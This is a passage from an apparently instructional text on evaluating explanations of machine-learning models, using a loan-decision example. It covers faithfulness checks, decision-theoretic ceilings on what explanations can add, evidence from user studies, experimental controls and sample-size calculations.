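CK had the same difficulty in the Austrian case, where the expert's check would have involved other people's scores. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company must give information containing other people's protected data to the authority or court, which balances the interests on both sides. A regulator with access to such data can compare approval rates between groups and rerun the model with only an applicant's race or sex changed. If Ana suspects discrimination, the most useful information her notice can include is the address of a body with the power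 to run these checks.

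## Testing the chosen form

Suppose the lender has decided to give its loan officers an importance chart. It won't know whether that was a good choice until someone tests the chart. It makes sense to check first that the chart accurately describes the model, then that it contains the information the officers need, and finally to test it with officers making real decisions. Each check takes more work than the one before, and if the chart fails one, the lender can skip the rest.

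The idea of such a ladder comes from Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, who sort evaluations into three levels:

- Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. It measures a formal stand-in for quality, such as the number of conditions in a rule.
- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. Volunteers might read an explanation and predict what the lender will do with an application.
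- Application-grounded evaluation gives the intended users the real task, such as deciding referred loan applications.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend evaluation without human participants mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. They leave open which proxies match which real tasks, so a good score on a proxy is a reason to continue testing.

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found that only 128 papers, or 0.7% of the literature it searched, included a test on human participants. The title overstates the problem a little, because only 253 papers made claims about human explainability.

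### Is the explanation true of the model?

A trial with users can't replace this check, because users often can't tell when an explanation is false. *How do I fool you?* (2019) describes a study of 41 domain experts in which misleading explanations led participants to trust a model that people found untrustworthy once they saw how it worked. The participants' answers seemed to depend mainly on whether race and gender appeared in the explanation, so a team that chose the most trusted explanation could have chosen a deceptive one.

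The right check depends on what the explanation claims. For Ana, it could look like this:

| Form | Claim | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Feature importances | Late payments cost her 20 points against Dina | Give her Dina's payment record and see if her score rises by 20 |
| Surrogate rule | The lender never approves anyone with two or more late payments | Run the model on other such applicants, including high earners |
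| Similar case | The lender treats her like Cara | Change her values to Cara's one at a time and see if the lender still declines her |
| Counterfactual | A debt of 10 would have got her a referral | Run the model once with that debt |

The surrogate rule fails and the other three claims pass. The importance score is this easy to check only because the lender's formula adds separate terms. For complex models, researchers have proposed many general measures of how faithful attributions are. But *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the M4 benchmark, these measures correlate weakly and can rank the same methods in contradictory orders. Testing the specific claim users will rely on is therefore safer than quoting one faithfulness score.

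Which other properties matter depends on what the explanation is for. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 crowd workers to rate the importance of 12 properties from 1 to 5. For auditing a model, faithfulness had the highest rating (4.66), and completeness, meaning that the explanation covers everything the model uses, was also near the top (4.28). For decision support, showing how certain the model is had the highest rating (4.31), and completeness got only 3.34.

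These are opinions, and many of the gaps are small, but they help in deciding what to check. A lender could reasonably reject an incomplete explanation for its auditor but accept the same one for a loan officer if it shows the model's uncertainty.

### Could it help at all?

An explanation can be perfectly true and still have no chance of improving a decision. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, offer a way to find this out before recruiting anyone. One writes down the possible actions, the unknown fact that determines which action is best, the payoff for each combination, and how likely each fact is. One then calculates the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who knows all the statistics and makes the best use of whatever they see:

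- R₀ is the payoff if they see nothing about the individual case.
- R(X) is the payoff if they see the whole case file, X.
- R(A) is the payoff if they see only A, the decision that a real user made without the explanation.

The information in the file can be worth at most R(X) − R₀, and an explanation could add at most R(X) − R(A) to what users already know.

An ideal decision-maker gains nothing from an explanation, because it contains no information that they couldn't in principle work out from the file and the model's output. Explanations can help only because real people miss things in the file, and R(X) is the upper limit on that help.

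Suppose the applications that reach the lender's officers fall into four groups of equal size. A repaid loan earns the lender 1, a default costs it 4, and a refusal earns nothing.

| Debt | Late payments | Share who repay | Average payoff from lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Few | 96% | 0.8 |
| Low | Many | 88% | 0.4 |
| High | Few | 84% | 0.2 |
| High | Many | 60% | −1.0 |

Lending to everyone earns 0.10 per application on average, so R₀ = 0.10. Lending to all but the last group earns 0.35, so R(X) = 0.35. If the officers refuse everyone with many late payments, they earn 0.25, so any explanation of the file could add at most 0.10 per application.

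The lender is considering two forms, a rule that covers only late payments and an importance chart that also has a bar for debt. The officers already use everything in the rule, so an ideal decision-maker who saw their decisions and the rule would still earn 0.25. If they also saw the debt bar, they could separate the applicants who repay 88% of the time from those who repay 60% of the time, and earn 0.35. The rule could help only if it prompted officers to look at debt, and there is little reason to expect that, so the lender can drop the rule without a trial.

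Sometimes the calculation shows that no form of explanation would help. If the officers already refused only the last group, they would earn 0.35, and no explanation of the file could improve on that. If a default cost 1 instead of 4, lending to each of the four groups would be profitable, so even perfect knowledge of the file wouldn't change the best decision for any applicant.

The ceiling assumes that the file contains everything the officers know, which is false if an officer also has a letter from Ben's bank. Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether the ideal decision-maker does better with the file and the officers' decisions than with the file alone. If so, the ceiling has to include the officers' extra information.

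Guo and colleagues tried the method on data from two earlier experiments. In one, people judged whether product reviews were positive. Most of the explanations added almost no useful information to people's own judgements, and those explanations had changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. In the other, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they did badly without help, and explanations raised accuracy by 8 to 10 percentage points. The calculation fits both results, but it was made after the experiments, and a prediction made before a trial would be stronger evidence.

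The method also needs a payoff, but some reasons for explaining a decision are hard to score. For example, the lender may owe Ana an explanation so that she can contest her result, even if the explanation improves no one's decisions. Jessica Hullman, replying to a reader of the blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, agrees that a fuller account should cover cases where the stated decision problem may be wrong.

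### Why cheap substitutes mislead

Trials on the real task are expensive, so researchers often give people an easier task or ask them which explanation they like. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested both shortcuts in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*. They showed people photographs of 24 plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain share of each plate's nutrients. A simulated AI explained its answers with either four similar plates or a list of the ingredients it had recognised.

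In the substitute task, 183 people saw the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the real task, another 102 people gave their own answers, and 65 of these people had the AI's advice and explanations.

| | Similar plates | Ingredient list |
|---|---|---|
| Substitute task: preferred by | 62% | 38% |
| Substitute task: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
| Real task: preferred by | 37% | 63% |
| Real task: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
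| Real task: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A team using the substitute task would have found no difference in accuracy between the two explanations, and one that asked people doing the real task for their preference would have chosen the ingredient list, which left people worse at catching the AI's errors. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that predicting the AI's answer forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can skim it. When 11 people thought aloud during the real task, 8 preferred the similar plates, as in the substitute task, perhaps because talking also made them pay attention.

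The comparison between the two explanations is fairly solid, since each person saw both and repeating the experiments gave the same main results. The evidence that explanations improved overall accuracy, from 68% to 74%, is weaker because only 19 people had advice without explanations, and the analysis seems to have treated about 2,000 answers from 84 people as independent.

Computed scores take even less effort. Researchers usually report measures for counterfactuals such as how many features change and how far the new case is from the original. Liedeker and colleagues compared seven such measures with 167 people's ratings of 85 counterfactuals about poisonous mushrooms, obesity and heart disease.

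Over all 85, only one of the seven measures correlated significantly with the combined rating. It compares how close the changed case is to known cases of its new class with how close it is to known cases of other classes. Its correlation of 0.31 accounts for about 9% of the variation in ratings, and the other six measures had correlations smaller than 0.1. Several measures had clearly negative correlations with ratings in the mushroom dataset, while correlations were mostly positive in the obesity dataset and never significant in the heart disease dataset. On average, combinations of measures predicted ratings worse than guessing the mean.

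Liedeker and colleagues conclude that people preferred smaller changes in the mushroom examples. The direction of this preference is uncertain, because 1 was the best rating on their scale and the paper doesn't mention reversing it. With only 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could also have missed weaker links between measures and ratings. Ratings are a poor guide to performance, so a measure that doesn't match them might still predict which counterfactuals help, but this would need to be tested in a trial.

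### Three fraud analysts

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations under conditions close to the real job. Three professional analysts reviewed suspicious orders from an online merchant, with the risk model the merchant used. In an earlier experiment by Jesus and others, explanations had significantly improved the same analysts' accuracy. But that experiment used orders of which half were fraudulent, compared with 15% in practice, and counted every mistake equally.

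The new study measured the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions. It estimated that blocking a genuine order costs 0.8 times the order's value, allowing for customers who pay another way and customers who never return. It put the cost of approving a fraudulent order at 3 times the order's value, because approval also leads to penalties and more fraud. The analysts could also pass an order to a senior colleague, as they can at work.

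| Shown with the order | Revenue lost, % | Accuracy, % | Seconds per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 9.5 | 76.6 | 79 |
| Risk score | 8.9 | 82.2 | 51 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7 | 81.9 | 67 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0 | 80.9 | 66 |
| Score and LIME | 11.6 | 83.2 | 58 |
| Score and random features | 9.0 | 82.7 | 56 |
| Score and irrelevant details | 9.7 | 81.2 | 62 |

The risk score made the analysts faster and more accurate, but it had no clear effect on revenue because they blocked fewer genuine orders without catching more fraud. Adding explanations did not significantly improve any measure. SHAP and TreeInterpreter, another attribution method, slowed the analysts significantly. LIME had the highest accuracy and the largest loss. Neither difference is significant, but the pattern illustrates how higher accuracy can come with a larger loss. The analysts still said they were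 sure of their decisions more often with real explanations than with the score alone.

Only about 75 of the 500 orders in each condition were fraudulent, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. The analysts also saw the conditions in a fixed order, which mixes the effect of explanations with that of practice. The revenue measure can't fully explain why the two experiments disagree, because ordinary accuracy didn't improve this time either. The share of fraud and the option to pass orders on had also changed, and any of these differences might matter.

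### Controls

A trial of an explanation needs at least four controls:

- Some people should get the advice without an explanation. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticise a well-known trial with five anaesthetists for leaving this out. The doctors did better with predictions and SHAP scores than with neither, which doesn't show that the scores helped.
- Others should get a placebo, which looks like an explanation but has no relevant content. In the experiment with fake hotel reviews, highlighting random words raised accuracy by 7 points, compared with 10 for the real highlights.
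- The model should be wrong in some cases, at a known rate, and everyone should see the same cases or a random selection. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) adds that people shouldn't be able to check the answer themselves, because then they don't need the explanation.
- The trial should measure what people do as well as what they think. In *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025), useful explanations significantly improved performance, but surveys alone would have suggested that they were no better than placebos or nothing.

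A rise in confidence can also be a placebo effect. In *Quality Without Usefulness*, Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) gave fluent explanations of energy forecasts to two language models standing in for readers. The explanations didn't improve accuracy on any of five tasks, and a placebo test showed that the extra confidence came from the presence of text, not its content. People may react differently, but a trial with people could easily include the same test.

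Tests of behaviour also need careful scoring. Hullman objects that counting every use of wrong advice as over-reliance penalises sensible decisions. If the advice is 90% likely to be right and an officer's own guess is 70% likely to be right, following the advice is the better choice, even though it will be wrong one time in ten. Scoring decisions by their average payoff over many cases avoids this problem.

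### How many people?

To compare two groups of equal size, a trial needs roughly

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 16 / d²

Here d is the true difference between the groups, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance threshold, and the 0.84 comes from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a difference that exists. The table applies the formula to the average effects in Haag's meta-analysis.

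| Comparison | d | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| Advice with an explanation, against no help | 0.52 | 60 |
| Attributions, against counterfactuals | 0.13 | 930 |
| Advice with an explanation, against advice alone | 0.09 | 1,940 |

Trials of explanations often have 20 to 60 people per group. With 20 per group, a trial has 80% power only for differences of at least about 0.9 standard deviations, and with 60, at least about 0.5. Trials of this size can show that the model's advice helps, but they are usually too small to detect what the explanation adds or which form of explanation is better.

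A significant result from a small trial can also mislead. If the true difference is 0.09 and each group has 50 people, the chance of a significant result is about 7%, compared with 5% if the explanation had no effect. The measured difference must be at least 0.39 to be significant, which is more than four times the true difference, and about one in nine significant results will favour the wrong group. A single small trial is therefore weak evidence, whether it favours one form or finds no difference.

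Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 user studies and found that most gave no reason for their sample size. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) did justify its sample size, calculating that it needed about 53 people per condition, assuming a medium effect. That assumption may be reasonable for studying how well people understand explanations, but a trial measuring people's decisions would be much too small if it used the same assumption.

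The test needs fewer people if each person uses both forms. If people's scores with the two forms correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.13 takes about 460 people in total instead of 1,860. But what people learn from one form can affect how they do with the other, so half of them should start with each.

A lender with ten loan officers can't run even a 460-person trial. It could randomly assign applications rather than officers, as the fraud study did, though the result would apply mainly to those ten officers. If two forms have passed the earlier checks and only a very large trial could detect a difference between them, the lender may as well choose the one that is quicker to read.
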